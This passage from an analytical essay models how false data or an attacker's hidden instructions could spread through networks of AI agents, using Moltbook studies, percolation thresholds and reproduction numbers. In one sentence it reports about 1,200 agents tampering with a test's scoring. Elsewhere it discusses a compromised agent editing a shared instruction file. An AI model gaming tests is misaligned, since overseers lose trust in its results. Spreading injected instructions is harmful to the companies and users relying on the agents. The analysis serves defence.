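Premise 2 makes a claim about "any one agent", which an average over pairs cannot establish. Suppose that 967 of the company's 1,000 agents each have a single link, to the same coordinating agent. The remaining 32 agents process documents in a line, each linked to the next, and the first is also linked to the coordinator. All links run both ways.

The average distance in this deployment is 2.97. From the coordinator, a fault can reach 968 other agents in one hop. From the far end of the line, a fault can reach only five other agents in five hops, and the average distance from there to the rest of the deployment is about 32.5. The line hardly affects the overall average because 94 per cent of all pairs of agents lie entirely outside it.

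More than 99.7 per cent of Facebook's users belonged to one connected group, and the two users farthest apart in that group were 41 hops from each other. Backstrom and colleagues note that such pairs are rare, which is why they have little effect on the average distance of 4.74 hops.

Markov's inequality does limit how many starting agents can be far from the others on average. If every pair has a path, the overall average distance is the mean of the agents' own averages. If that overall average is 3 hops, at most two-fifths of the agents can average six or more hops to the others. This limit is useful if a fault is equally likely to start at any agent. But the agents that read suppliers' quotations are more likely than most to take in a wrong price or an attacker's hidden instructions, so the company should measure distances from those agents.

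An average distance can also be short because it covers few pairs. In the Swedish part of Facebook at the start of 2007, the average was just under six hops, but only about 10 per cent of pairs had any path between them.

### How far a limited number of links can reach

If no agent has many links, there is a ceiling on how many agents a fault can reach in a few hops. Let d be the largest number of links that any agent has. The starting agent reaches at most d others in one hop. Each of those has at most d − 1 further links, since one of its links leads back to the start, so the second hop adds at most d(d − 1) agents. The third adds at most d(d − 1)², and so on. Adding these up, and counting the starting agent, gives the most agents that h hops can reach when d is greater than 2:

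1 + d((d − 1)^h − 1)/(d − 2).

| Most links per agent (d) | One hop | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops | Five hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 17 | 53 | 161 | 485 |
| 10 | 11 | 101 | 911 | 8,201 | 73,811 |

With at most four links per agent, a fault in the thousand-agent company cannot reach half of the agents within five hops, wherever it starts and however the links are arranged. By the same count, the average distance between agents is at least about 5.3 hops, even if every agent's links lead to as many new agents as possible. With ten links per agent, the minimum is about 3.0 hops, so an average of 3 is only just possible.

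Most networks stay well below the ceiling, which can be reached only if no two paths lead to the same agent. Clustering makes such overlaps common. On the plain ring with ten links per agent, a fault reaches only 31 agents in three hops, counting the first, compared with a ceiling of 911.

A hub removes the limit, because d in the formula is the largest number of links any agent has, not the average. The deployment with the coordinator and the line has only 999 links, fewer than two per agent on average, but the coordinator has 968 of them, so most agents are within two hops of each other. A shared price file that every agent can read and write has the same effect. Newman describes a version of the small-world model in which a few extra members, each with links all over the ring, replace the shortcuts. Even one such member makes the paths short if it has enough links.

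A cap on links can limit reach only if it also applies to shared resources. Facebook allowed each user at most 5,000 friends, so nobody could have more than about 25 million people within two hops, or 3.5 per cent of the users in 2011. At three hops, the limit was far above the total number of users.

### Two senses of "bound"

The claim that distance bounds the spread of a fault can mean two things. The first is that distance is the fewest hops a fault needs to reach an agent, so a fault that has made h hops can have affected only agents within distance h of where it started. This is true however agents treat what they receive, provided that the map includes every link.

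In the other sense, distance is the number of hops the fault will take, so every agent within distance h is affected after h hops. Newman assumes this in a simple model of disease, in which the first case infects all its neighbours, then they infect all of theirs, and so on. The number of people infected after t steps then equals the number within distance t of the first case. This holds only if every link passes the fault on at once.

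Among the six agents from purchasing and support, the number of hops between two agents doesn't determine how soon a false price gets from one to the other, or whether it does. A, which reads quotations, is one hop from C, which keeps the price list. Suppose that C reads A's figures from a file that updates overnight, while B writes to C within a minute of hearing from A. The false price then reaches C through B hours before it could arrive directly from A. If C compares each new price with last month's and rejects the $14, the false price never reaches support, even though D, the support agent that looks up product facts, is only two hops from A.

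A route traced through the logs, like a completed chain in the letter study, may be longer than the shortest path, so its length is an upper limit on the distance. If the false price took six hops to reach a support agent, the next fault might reach the same agent in only two.

The first sense is useful for containment. If no agent or file has more than four links, at most 485 agents can have the false price after five hops. But the claim that one bad agent soon affects most of a deployment uses the second sense, so it depends on how likely a fault is to cross each link.

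## How AI agents are connected in practice

Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents that launched in late January 2026, is the best-documented test of premise 1, that agent deployments have short average paths. Agents post in Reddit-style topic communities called submolts, comment on one another's posts and vote, while people mostly watch. Moltbook differs from a company's deployment in that its agents run on their owners' machines and have no common task. Some accounts may belong to people, since the platform at first did little to check who ran them. But anyone can download the posts and comments, so several groups of researchers have mapped who replies to whom.

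### Average paths of about three hops

In *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, Holtz (2026) mapped Moltbook's first three and a half days. Holtz drew a link wherever one agent had replied to another's post or comment, which gave 63,246 links among 5,981 agents. To measure distances, Holtz treated every link as two-way and used only the largest connected group, which contained over 97 per cent of the agents. The average path was 2.91 hops and the diameter was 41. Such a wide gap suggests that a few agents sit at the end of a long chain.

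The network Holtz studied is a small-world network by the usual definition, because its average path length is about the same as a random network's but its clustering is much higher. Its 5,981 agents had about 21 links each. A random network with the same number of agents and links would have an average path length of about ln 5,981 / ln 21, or 2.9 hops, and a clustering coefficient of only about 0.004. Holtz measured a clustering coefficient of 0.470, averaged over the agents.

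The clustering is lower, at 0.043, when calculated by counting triangles across the whole network. An agent with two neighbours has a clustering of 1 if those two are linked, and the average over agents gives it the same weight as a hub. The network-wide formula gives hubs far more weight because an agent with 1,000 neighbours has 499,500 pairs of neighbours. Few of those pairs have replied to each other, so hubs pull the figure down.

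*Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (Ting, Minetaki and colleagues, 2026) found an average path of 3.44 hops, a diameter of 9 and a clustering coefficient of 0.109, which is still about ten times what random links would give. The sample was much smaller, with 3,050 posts and 5,839 comments. It appears to cover about 380 agents, based on the average number of links per agent (4.164) and the share of possible links that exist (0.011).

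### What counts as a link

Some of the difference between the two studies probably comes from sampling. Ting and colleagues planned to collect 10,000 posts, but limits on access to platform data stopped them at 3,050. Every missing comment can remove a link, which tends to lengthen the paths between the agents that remain. A small sample can also leave out the agents at the end of a long chain, which would explain a diameter of 9 instead of 41.

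The definition of a link matters even more. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) builds two networks from the same twelve days of Moltbook data. The first links two agents if one commented on the other's post, and the second links them if both posted in the same submolt.

| Study | What counts as a link | Agents | Average links per agent | Links that run both ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
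| Holtz | A reply to a post or comment | 5,981 | 21 | 19.7% |
| Price and colleagues | A comment on a post | 14,067 | 15 | 1.0% |
| Price and colleagues | Posting in the same submolt | 10,191 | about 6,300 | all, by definition |

The shared-submolt network has about 32 million links, so 62 per cent of all pairs of agents are one hop apart. Nearly all of these links could come from a single submolt, because 8,000 agents posting in one place make 32 million pairs. Large casts created links in the same way in the film-actor network. Two agents that post in the same large submolt may never read each other's posts, so most of these links are weak evidence of where a false statement could spread.

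Reciprocity, the share of links that run both ways, also depends on the data. Price and colleagues had only direct comments on posts, at most 100 per post, so their map leaves out the link back to a commenter when an author replies under its own post. Holtz's map includes these links. Still, Holtz's 20 per cent looks high for the platform as a whole. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) found 3.3 per cent in 6.7 million comments collected over 40 days.

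### Why a reply network overstates spread

An agent that comments on another's post has normally read it, so text has passed from the author to the commenter. Text passes back only if the author reads the comment. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4 per cent of post authors never commented in their own threads. Some may have read the comments without replying, but there is little sign that most links carry text both ways.

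The direction of links greatly affects how many agents can reach one another. Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks*, mapped 39,924 Moltbook agents. If links are treated as two-way, 99.9 per cent of the agents belong to one connected group, but if direction counts, the largest group whose members can all reach one another contains only 33.5 per cent. Pairs within that group, about 11 per cent of all pairs (0.335 × 0.335), have a path in both directions. Other pairs may have a path in one direction or none. Ting and colleagues' sample of roughly 380 agents contained 366 such groups, so nearly every agent was in a group of its own.

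These maps combine replies from different days, so even a path that follows the direction of reading may not have been able to carry a failure. Suppose a purchasing agent wrote a post on Monday and learned the false price on Wednesday, and a support agent read the post on Friday. The map shows a path from the source of the price to the support agent, but the price could not have travelled along it.

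Conversations on Moltbook also rarely go beyond direct replies to a post. Holtz measured the depth of each comment, counting a direct reply as depth 1 and a reply to that reply as depth 2. The mean depth was 1.07, and 93.5 per cent of comments received no reply. For a false statement to travel three hops, an agent would usually have to read it in one thread and repeat it in another.

Replying to a post doesn't prove that an agent believed it or acted on it. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, compared agents' posts from just before and just after they commented on someone else's post. The later posts were no closer in meaning to the post the agent had commented on than the earlier ones were, and the result was much the same for randomly chosen posts the agent had not commented on. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*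 (2026) likewise treats a reply as evidence of association, not causation.

*MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, provides some evidence the other way. It found that hostile posts early in a thread led to more conflict in later replies. Both results can be true, since an agent may match the tone of its thread and then return to its usual subjects. Li and colleagues' test would also miss the kind of fault that matters most to a company, because an agent could copy the $14 price into one message while the general subject of its posts stayed the same.

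Reply networks can also understate exposure, because agents read many posts without replying to them. Moltbook's reply data therefore support premise 1 if links are treated as two-way, but they are poor evidence of how many agents a fault would reach.

### Layouts for agents at work

On Moltbook, the links are whatever replies the agents happen to make. At work, someone usually decides in advance which agents exchange output. Suppose that the appliance company assigns ten agents to process suppliers' quotations. It could arrange them in several ways:

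- In a chain, each agent passes its result to the next. One reads the quotation, another checks the part number, and so on until the last one places the order.
- In a tree, one agent supervises three others, each of which supervises two more.
- In a star, an orchestrator gives tasks to nine workers and collects their results. The workers have no links to one another.
- In a complete graph, every agent can send messages to every other, as in a group chat.
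- In an open network, agents look for partners as they need them, so the links change with the work.

If all links run both ways, the distances are as follows.

| Layout for ten agents | Links | Average path | Diameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 9 | 3.67 | 9 |
| Tree (1 + 3 + 6) | 9 | 2.6 | 4 |
| Star | 9 | 1.8 | 2 |
| Complete graph | 45 | 1 | 1 |
| Open, three partners each | 15 | at least 1.67 | at least 2 |

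The chain, tree and star have the same number of links, yet the average path in the chain is about twice as long as in the star. In the star, 9 of the 45 pairs include the orchestrator and are one hop apart, while the other 36 are two hops apart, so the average is 81 / 45 = 1.8 hops. The lowest possible average for the open network assumes that no two partners of an agent are partners of each other and that every agent reaches all the others within two hops. Real agents would probably choose partners less evenly and have longer paths.

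The differences in average path length grow with the number of agents. For n agents, the average path is (n + 1)/3 hops in a chain and 2 − 2/n in a star. With 1,000 agents, that is about 334 hops in the chain and just under 2 in the star. Paths average 5.6 hops in a tree of 1,111 agents, where each supervisor has ten agents directly below it and there are three levels under the top agent. A complete graph always averages one hop, but it needs 499,500 links for 1,000 agents.

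Of these layouts, only the open network could be a small-world network in the strict sense. The chain, tree and star contain no triangles, so their clustering is zero, and the complete graph has every possible link. A star still has very short paths, and a fault at its centre can reach every other agent in one hop. An organisation that tests for the small-world pattern could therefore miss the star.

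Direction also matters in these layouts. If agents in the chain only pass work forward, a wrong price from the third agent can reach the seven after it but not the two before it. In a star, an error by one worker reaches the others only if the orchestrator includes it in their tasks. Experiments can show what happens when a faulty agent is placed at different points in such layouts.

Two standards make open networks easier to build. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents describe what they can do, find one another and exchange tasks directly. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives an agent a common way to use tools and data sources. An open network may start with few links and gain more as agents find useful partners, so a diagram drawn at setup can soon be out of date.

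*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) attributes the links between agents in real deployments to deliberate design, agents' own search for partners and differences in how active the agents are. The paper also cites an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files while tampering with the scoring of a test. That is nearly 60 items per agent, enough to join most of them in one network, but the number of links separating one agent from another cannot be calculated from these totals alone.

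The company figures don't include a measured average path for a whole deployment either. Microsoft's count of its agents doesn't include the distances between them, and DBS Bank's chains show how agents are connected for only one kind of task. Without that measurement, Moltbook's three hops are not a safe estimate for companies.

### Links through shared resources

A layout diagram may leave out links like the company's price file. A memory store, a server that runs tools for many agents, or a library of skills (files of instructions for particular tasks) can form the same kind of link.

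Suppose m agents can all read from and write to one memory store. Any two of them are then at most two hops apart, one into the store and one out of it. This takes m links, one per agent. With 1,000 agents, that is 1,000 links, whereas linking every pair directly would take 499,500.

A diagram can leave out connections that shorten the paths between agents. In a chain, the ten quotation agents are an average of 3.67 hops apart. If all ten also use one memory store, the nine neighbouring pairs are still one hop apart, but the other 36 pairs are two hops apart. The average falls to 1.8, the same as in a star, although the diagram still shows a chain.

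Separate stores help less than they might seem to if any agent uses several of them. Suppose a company has four stores, one each for its purchasing agents, support agents, coding agents and other agents, and one reporting agent reads from and writes to all four. Any agent can then reach any other in at most four hops: to its own store, to the reporting agent, to the other agent's store and to the other agent.

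A shared resource links agents only if it can carry something from one to another. A calculator that keeps no record of earlier requests can't do this, and neither can a skill library that only the company's staff can edit, though a mistake in the library would be a shared cause of failure for the agents that use it. A store that does link agents can expose them to a fault for longer than a message would, because a false entry can mislead new readers until someone corrects it, even after the agent that wrote it has stopped running.

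Nearly every agent on Moltbook reads the same instruction file. In the usual setup, as Zerhoudi and colleagues describe it, an agent fetches the file from the platform's server every 30 minutes and follows it step by step. When the platform rewrote the file around 1 March 2026, posts per day fell by 48 per cent. The comparison covers only the four days after the change, and the platform had changed other rules a few days earlier, so the file may not account for the whole fall. The wording of the instructions also mattered, as agents mostly ignored general encouragement to vote for good posts until the file made voting an explicit step.

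The platform writes this file and the agents only read it, so it is a possible common cause of failure rather than a link between agents. But if a compromised agent gained permission to edit the file, it would be two hops from every agent that fetches it. Agents on Moltbook have discussed a related danger. The most-commented post in one 30-day collection warned that nothing proves who wrote the skill files agents install.

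### Hubs or scattered shortcuts

In the Watts–Strogatz model, short paths come from shortcuts scattered across a network whose members all have similar numbers of links. Moltbook's links are distributed far less evenly. The median agent in Holtz's data received replies from six others and replied to one, while the average for both was 11.7. If every agent had about seven links, placed at random, the average path would be around 4.5 hops. The measured average of 2.91 hops suggests that a minority of agents with many links shortens the paths considerably.

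One account in Price and colleagues' data commented on posts by 3,473 other agents, a quarter of the network. If links count as two-way, any two of those agents are within two hops of each other through this account. But most of the traffic ran one way, from the agents who wrote the posts to the account that commented on them, so a fault may reach this account more easily than it spreads from it.

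*MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) measured how much of the network depends on such agents. It used betweenness, which counts how many of the shortest paths between other agents pass through a given agent. In a star, the orchestrator has all the betweenness. On Moltbook, the top 1 per cent of agents had about 46 per cent of the betweenness but only 12 per cent of the links. A link in this network means that two agents reacted to the same post or comment during a burst of activity, defined by default as at least five agents within ten minutes. The betweenness figure therefore shows which agents connect different bursts, and the share in a reply network could be different.

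Reply networks offer a more direct test. Sodano and colleagues removed agents from their map and measured the largest connected group that remained, treating links as two-way. After they removed 1 per cent of the agents at random, the group still contained 99 per cent of the network. When they removed the 1 per cent that had commented on the most other agents, it contained only 75 per cent. About a quarter of the agents had been connected to the rest only through about 400 accounts. Scattered shortcuts would not produce this result, because no small set of agents would hold so many of the links.

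Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, randomly rewired the links in a network of 17,417 accounts while keeping each account's number of links the same. The largest connected group stayed about the same size, so the unequal numbers of links were enough to explain this. In the original network, accounts with many links tended to connect to accounts with few, as in a star. Clustering was also higher than in the rewired networks, so hubs do not fully explain the structure.

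Moltbook's short paths may therefore be due more to hubs than to scattered shortcuts. But when Li and colleagues mapped each day separately, they found that the most influential agents changed from day to day, so a map that covers several weeks may combine hubs that were never active together. In a company, orchestrators and shared stores are likely to be more permanent. They are also easier to find if the company records which agents can write to each store and which can read it.

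## The chance that a fault crosses each link

Premise 3 is that a fault is likely to cross each link. In their 1998 paper, Watts and Strogatz showed how much this matters by simulating a simple disease on the rewired ring. One member starts infected. Each infected member stays infectious for one time step, in which it passes the disease to each healthy neighbour with probability r. After that it can neither spread the disease nor catch it again. The simulation runs until the disease has infected everyone or died out.

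With r = 1, every link carries the disease, and the time it took to infect everyone fell with rewiring in almost the same way as the average path length. After a few per cent of the links had moved, that time was nearly as short as in a random network. With a lower r, the disease may die out early, so Watts and Strogatz looked for the value of r at which it reached half of the members. That value also dropped rapidly as the first shortcuts appeared.

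Shortcuts therefore make a certain spread faster and an uncertain spread wider. But the two effects need very different numbers of shortcuts.

### Thinning the network

Suppose that an agent with the false $14 price gets one chance to pass it across each of its links, and succeeds each time with probability p. (From here on, p is this transmission probability, not the share of rewired links as in the Watts–Strogatz model.) The chance of each outcome is the same whether a link's success is decided when the price arrives or beforehand. We can therefore keep each link in the map with probability p, delete the others, and see which agents still have a path to the first one. Those agents receive the false price. Physicists call this model bond percolation.

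Becchetti, Clementi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Percolation and Epidemic Processes in One-Dimensional Small-World Networks* that the agents affected within t steps have the same probability distribution as the agents within t hops of the source in the thinned network. An agent's distance from the source in the thinned network therefore gives the fault's arrival time, but nobody knows in advance which links will be missing.

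The six agents from purchasing and support show what thinning does. With certain transmission, a price that starts at A reaches all five of the others. With p = 0.5, the chances are lower:

- C gets the price directly from A half of the time. If that link fails, the price can still come through B, which adds 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. The total is 0.625, and by symmetry it is the same for B.
- D can get it only from C, with probability 0.625 × 0.5 = 0.31.
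- E and F each get it with probability 0.31 × 0.625, or about 0.20.

On average the price reaches about two other agents instead of five, although the distances on the company's map are the same as before.

The calculation assumes that links succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful for agents that share a model and its blind spots.

### The threshold on a ring with shortcuts

Becchetti and colleagues studied a ring of n agents in which each agent has a link to the next one on either side. They added shortcuts between random pairs, so that each agent has c shortcuts on average. Since every shortcut has two ends, there are about cn/2 of them in all. The spreading threshold is the transmission probability above which one fault can reach a fixed share of a very large network. For this ring, they proved that it is

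(√(c² + 6c + 1) − c − 1) / (2c).

If p is above the threshold by any fixed margin, a fault at a single agent can reach a fixed share of all agents within a number of steps proportional to log n. The chance of this stays above some positive constant, however large the network. A large outbreak is nearly certain if the fault starts at enough agents at once, and the number needed also grows as log n. If p is below the threshold by a fixed margin, a fault from one agent almost certainly dies out after affecting at most a number of agents proportional to log n. That limit doubles when the network grows from a thousand agents to a million.

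The formula comes from counting how many new agents each affected agent brings in. Suppose that the price has just crossed a shortcut to a new part of the ring. It spreads in both directions until it meets a link that fails. On one side, it reaches the first neighbour with probability p, the second with probability p², and so on, which adds up to p/(1 − p) agents on average. With both sides and the agent where the price landed, the affected stretch contains (1 + p)/(1 − p) agents. An affected agent has pc working shortcuts on average, and each of them starts a new stretch, so each affected agent leads to

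pc(1 + p)/(1 − p)

others. An outbreak can keep growing if this number is above one, and the threshold is the value of p that makes it exactly one.

Moore and Newman, in *Epidemics and percolation in small-world networks*, had already derived the same formula with methods from statistical physics and found that it agreed well with simulations of a million members. A full proof is harder because two stretches can overlap, and simple counting then counts some agents twice. Becchetti and colleagues cut every stretch off at a fixed length and ignored any that began too close to agents already reached, so their count could be too low but not too high.

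### Fifty shortcuts and five hundred

If the appliance company's 1,000 agents form this thin ring, with two neighbours each, the average path without shortcuts is 250 hops. With fifty random shortcuts (c = 0.1), the path-length formula of Newman and colleagues gives an average of about 23 hops, which is several hops too low. Barbour and Reinert proved in *Small worlds* that the formula is correct only to a first approximation when there are many shortcuts.

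The same 50 shortcuts lower the spreading threshold only from 1 to 0.84. Lowering it to 0.41 takes 500 shortcuts (c = 1).

The percentage by which shortcuts reduce the average path length depends on the total number of shortcuts, but the threshold depends on the number per agent. If the ring grows to 100,000 agents and still has only fifty shortcuts, they cut the average path by about 90 per cent, but the threshold rises to 0.998. To keep it at 0.84, the company would need 5,000 shortcuts.

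Fifty shortcuts have 100 ends, so a ring of 1,000 agents has an average of one end every ten places. If a fault always crosses each link, it needs only a few extra hops to reach a shortcut. If it crosses each link half of the time, the chance of crossing ten links in a row is 1 in 1,024, and most outbreaks end before they reach a shortcut.

Moore and Newman derived a formula for the average outbreak size below the threshold in *Exact solution of site and bond percolation on small-world networks*. Newman, Jensen and Ziff (2001) give an equation for the share of the network that a large outbreak reaches above the threshold in *Percolation and epidemics in a two-dimensional small world*. For the thin ring, the two formulas give these values.

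| Transmission probability | No shortcuts | 50 shortcuts | 500 shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.9 agents | 2.0 agents | 4.2 agents |
| 0.5 | 3 agents | 3.5 agents | 44% of agents |
| 0.8 | 9 agents | 32 agents | 95% of agents |
| 0.9 | 19 agents | 52% of agents | 99% of agents |

The entries in agents are averages and include the first agent. Each percentage is both the share of agents that a large outbreak affects and the chance that a fault at a random agent causes one, since the first agent has to belong to the large connected group that remains after the thinning. With 500 shortcuts and p = 0.5, the price therefore reaches about 440 agents in 44 per cent of cases and only a few in the rest. Both formulas assume a very large ring, so the values for 1,000 agents are approximate, especially near the threshold.

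At p = 0.5, fifty shortcuts shorten the average path by about nine-tenths but raise the average outbreak only from 3 agents to 3.5. Anyone who judged the danger by path length alone would greatly overestimate it. At p = 0.9, the average outbreak is 19 agents without the shortcuts, but with them an outbreak can affect half of the company.

A fault whose chance of crossing each link is only just above the threshold also spreads slowly. Newman and Watts found in simulations that paths within the largest affected group are longest near the threshold, where few alternative routes are open. As the probability rises further, more routes stay open and the paths become shorter.

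### Thicker rings

On the thin ring, one failed link stops the price in that direction. If each agent has four neighbours, two on either side, three links span every gap between adjacent agents, and all three must fail to break the ring there. Moore and Newman's formula for this case gives a threshold of about 0.54 with fifty shortcuts among 1,000 agents, compared with about 0.84 on the thin ring. With 500 shortcuts, the threshold is about 0.27, compared with about 0.41.

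They did not extend the calculation to more neighbours because it quickly becomes tedious, but counting links gives a rough answer for the ring with ten neighbours per agent. Fifteen links pass over each point on that ring. With p = 0.5, the chance that all fifteen fail is 1 in 32,768, so a ring of 1,000 agents usually has no complete break. The false price would reach nearly every agent even without shortcuts. The spread would be slow, because the average path on this ring is 50 hops even when every link works. Shortcuts on this ring therefore mainly affect how fast the price spreads, whereas on the thin ring they determine whether it spreads widely.

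In theory, a plain ring has a threshold of 1 however many neighbours each agent has, because a long enough ring will have breaks somewhere. A ring of a thousand agents is too short for this result to be a useful guide.

A company's agents often resemble a thick ring locally, since everyone in a group may read the same files. But groups in a company do not overlap the way neighbourhoods on a ring do, so a price that easily reaches all 150 purchasing agents may have only a few links through which it can spread to other groups.

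### Agents that have no use for the fault

Some agents, such as those in recruitment, will not take up the false price over any link. Moore and Newman model this by making a random share of the members susceptible and letting the disease pass to every susceptible neighbour. They simulated a million members with ten neighbours each and one shortcut for every 100 ring links, the same density as fifty shortcuts among 1,000 agents. They predicted a threshold at a susceptible share of 0.401. Outbreaks affected about 5 per cent of the susceptible members at a share of 0.40, and typically between 50 and 100 per cent in the runs from 0.45 to 0.60.

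On the thin ring, the effects of the two kinds of protection multiply. If 90 per cent of agents would use the price and each link carries it 90 per cent of the time, the product is 0.81. That is below the threshold of 0.84 for fifty shortcuts, although either figure alone would be above it.

### Degree, hubs and the length of shortcuts

Becchetti and colleagues also show that in any layout where no agent has more than d links, the threshold is at least 1/(d − 1). With at most four links per agent, a fault that crosses each link less than a third of the time cannot cause a large outbreak in a large network. With at most ten links, this is guaranteed only for probabilities below one in nine. In a group chat of 1,000 agents, where everyone has 999 links, the threshold is about 0.001.

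Premise 3 is therefore stronger than the argument needs. The chance that a fault crosses each link only has to be high enough for the fault to spread through the particular network, and it can be low if agents have many links. Experiments have to establish what that chance is for real agents.

The threshold also depends on how evenly the links are distributed. It is 0.5 if the company places its 500 shortcuts so that each of its 1,000 agents has exactly one, but 0.41 if it places them at random, so that some agents get several and others get none. Even 350 shortcuts placed at random give a slightly lower threshold than 500 placed evenly. Becchetti and colleagues attribute the difference to the few agents with many links. These hubs are modest in their model, but some Moltbook accounts have thousands of links, so the formula for randomly placed shortcuts probably overstates how safe such a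 network is.

Shortcuts must also be long to spread a fault widely. *Bond Percolation in Small-World Graphs with Power-Law Distribution* (Becchetti, Clementi and colleagues, 2022) gives each agent one shortcut on average and makes long ones rarer, with a probability that falls as a power of the length. If the power is below two, a fault can reach a fixed share of the agents at some transmission probability p below 1. If it is above two, outbreaks in a very large network stay of order log n for any p below 1, even 0.99, because the shortcuts act like a few extra links between near neighbours. The small-world effect on path length also disappears at power two. Five hundred extra links between purchasing agents and their closest colleagues would thus do much less to spread a fault than 500 links across the company.

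### Correction and the reproduction number

So far, an affected agent has had one chance to pass the fault across each link. Real agents may repeat the false price for days, or until someone corrects them. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of agents to which one affected agent passes the fault while the rest are still sound. In epidemic models where everyone mixes with everyone, an outbreak can grow if R is above one.

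Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, calculate R for a false claim among language-model agents. In their model, an agent is in one of four states:

- The claim is absent from its current work.
- It has received the claim but not yet repeated it.
- It uses the claim or passes it on as true.
- It rejects the claim and still has the evidence against it.

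An agent in the last state can lose that evidence, for example when its context is cleared, and may then pick up the claim again. If all agents are alike and each has k links, the formula is

R = q × τ × k,

where q is the chance that an exposed agent goes on to repeat the claim, and τ is the average number of times that an affected agent exposes each neighbour before its correction. Faster correction lowers τ. Checking a claim before repeating it lowers q, as does giving agents the right information beforehand. When agents have unequal numbers of links, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of links replaces k. It is never smaller than the average number of links, and hubs raise it.

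Suppose a purchasing agent with the false price exposes each of its contacts 0.3 times on average before someone corrects it, and one exposed agent in four repeats the price. With 10 links, R is 0.25 × 0.3 × 10 = 0.75, and the error tends to die out. With 20 links, R is 1.5, and the error tends to grow.

This assumes that the agent gives each contact the same attention no matter how many contacts it has. Niu and colleagues also consider a sender that divides a fixed budget, b, equally among its contacts. Then R = q × b, which does not depend on k. If the purchasing agent sends a total of three messages about the price, R is 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 whether it has ten links or 20. The result holds for every layout, including those with hubs, as long as all agents are equally susceptible and each has at least one recipient.

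They simulated both cases with 32 agents, ran each setting 500 times, and counted an outbreak when at least seven agents had repeated the claim. With fixed exposure per link and q = 1/3, the share of runs with an outbreak rose from 4.6 per cent with 16 links per agent to 19.6 per cent with 30, and R rose from 0.64 to 1.20. With a fixed budget and q = 2/3, R was 1.2 at every density, but the share of runs with an outbreak still varied between 15.8 and 28.2 per cent. Under a fixed budget, the number of links therefore does not affect average early growth, but it can still affect how far an error spreads.

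A small test with a real model followed the per-link rule. Niu and colleagues gave a false answer to one of six copies of grok-4.3, over 36 invented tasks. On average, exactly a third of that copy's neighbours adopted the answer, which was 0.67 neighbours with two links per agent, 1.33 with four and 1.67 with five. But the task displayed a reliability score for each source, and the model chose the source with the higher score whenever the two scores differed. The experiment therefore confirms that more links mean more exposures, but it does not measure how readily agents believe false claims in ordinary work.

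### Fewer links can cost accuracy

Cutting links lowers R but also leaves each agent with fewer answers it can use to catch mistakes. Niu and colleagues give an example in which each of 32 agents has a 65 per cent chance of being right on its own and takes a majority vote with its neighbours. To be right at least 90 per cent of the time, an agent needs 16 neighbours. With τ = 0.12 and q = 1/3, any number of links from 16 to 24 per agent meets the accuracy target and keeps R below one, but with q = 2/3, no network does both.

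The voting example assumes that agents' errors are independent, but the errors of agents on the same model are not. Extra links may therefore improve accuracy less than the example suggests, while still exposing agents to more faults.

### What R leaves out

Other models of errors among agents use similar tests. In *From Spark to Fire*, an error grows when the rate at which agents adopt it, multiplied by the largest eigenvalue of the network, exceeds the rate at which they drop it. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* defines a reproduction number as the expected number of further false contributions that one false claim produces.

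On small-world networks, these tests can predict that an error will spread when it will die out. With one attempt per link, the first agent on a plain ring affects 2p others on average, so R passes 1 at p = 0.5. The true threshold is p = 1, because every later agent has only one neighbour left to affect. At p = 0.9, R is 1.8, but the average outbreak reaches only 19 agents. With 500 random shortcuts, an outbreak needs an R of about 1.24, according to Becchetti and colleagues. They also show that the eigenvalue test gives too low a threshold on the small-world networks they studied, for example 1/3 instead of 0.41. The model of Niu and colleagues is not directly comparable, since its agents can adopt a claim more than once, but it also does not account for an agent's neighbours often being affected already. An R below 1 is therefore better evidence that an error will die out than an R above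 1 is that it will spread.

Whether a company's agents are closer to the per-link case or the fixed-budget case depends on how they communicate. An agent limited to 20 direct messages a day has something like a fixed budget. An agent that writes to the price file is closer to the per-link case, because one entry exposes every agent that reads it, and each new reader adds to R.

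## Faults that need more than one source to spread

Premise 4, like the formula for R, assumes that a single exposure can be enough to affect an agent. That is reasonable for a virus, but a bookkeeping agent that sees the $14 price in one message may ignore it until three colleagues have used it. Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, showed that shortcuts do much less to spread this kind of fault and can even stop it.

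### Sources and exposures

A simple contagion can spread through contact with one source, while a complex contagion requires contact with two or more different sources. The distinction depends on the number of sources, not the number of exposures, so ten messages from the same agent count as one source. A disease can take many exposures to infect someone and still be a simple contagion. If each exposure infects a person with probability P, then E exposures infect with probability 1 − (1 − P)^E. At P = 0.1, ten exposures infect 65 per cent of people, but all ten can come from one carrier.

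Centola and Macy give four reasons why people wait for a second source, and at least two could apply to software agents. One is credibility, since a surprising story is more believable when different people tell it. Another is that some choices are useful only once others have made them, as when agents have to settle on a common file format.

### A ring with a threshold of two

Suppose the company's 1,000 agents form a ring, each linked to the two nearest agents on either side, and an agent adopts the false price once two of its neighbours hold it. Agents 0 and 1 hold it at the start. Agent 2 is linked to both, so it adopts the price in the first round, as does agent 999 on the other side. Agent 3 is linked to agent 1 but not to agent 0, so it has to wait until agent 2 adopts the price. The price advances one place per round in each direction and takes 499 rounds to reach everyone. If one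 source were enough, it would advance two places per round in each direction and take 250 rounds.

Adding a shortcut between agents 0 and 500 cuts the time from 250 rounds to about 125 when the threshold is one. When the threshold is two, the spread still takes 499 rounds, because agent 500 receives the price from only one source and waits for a second.

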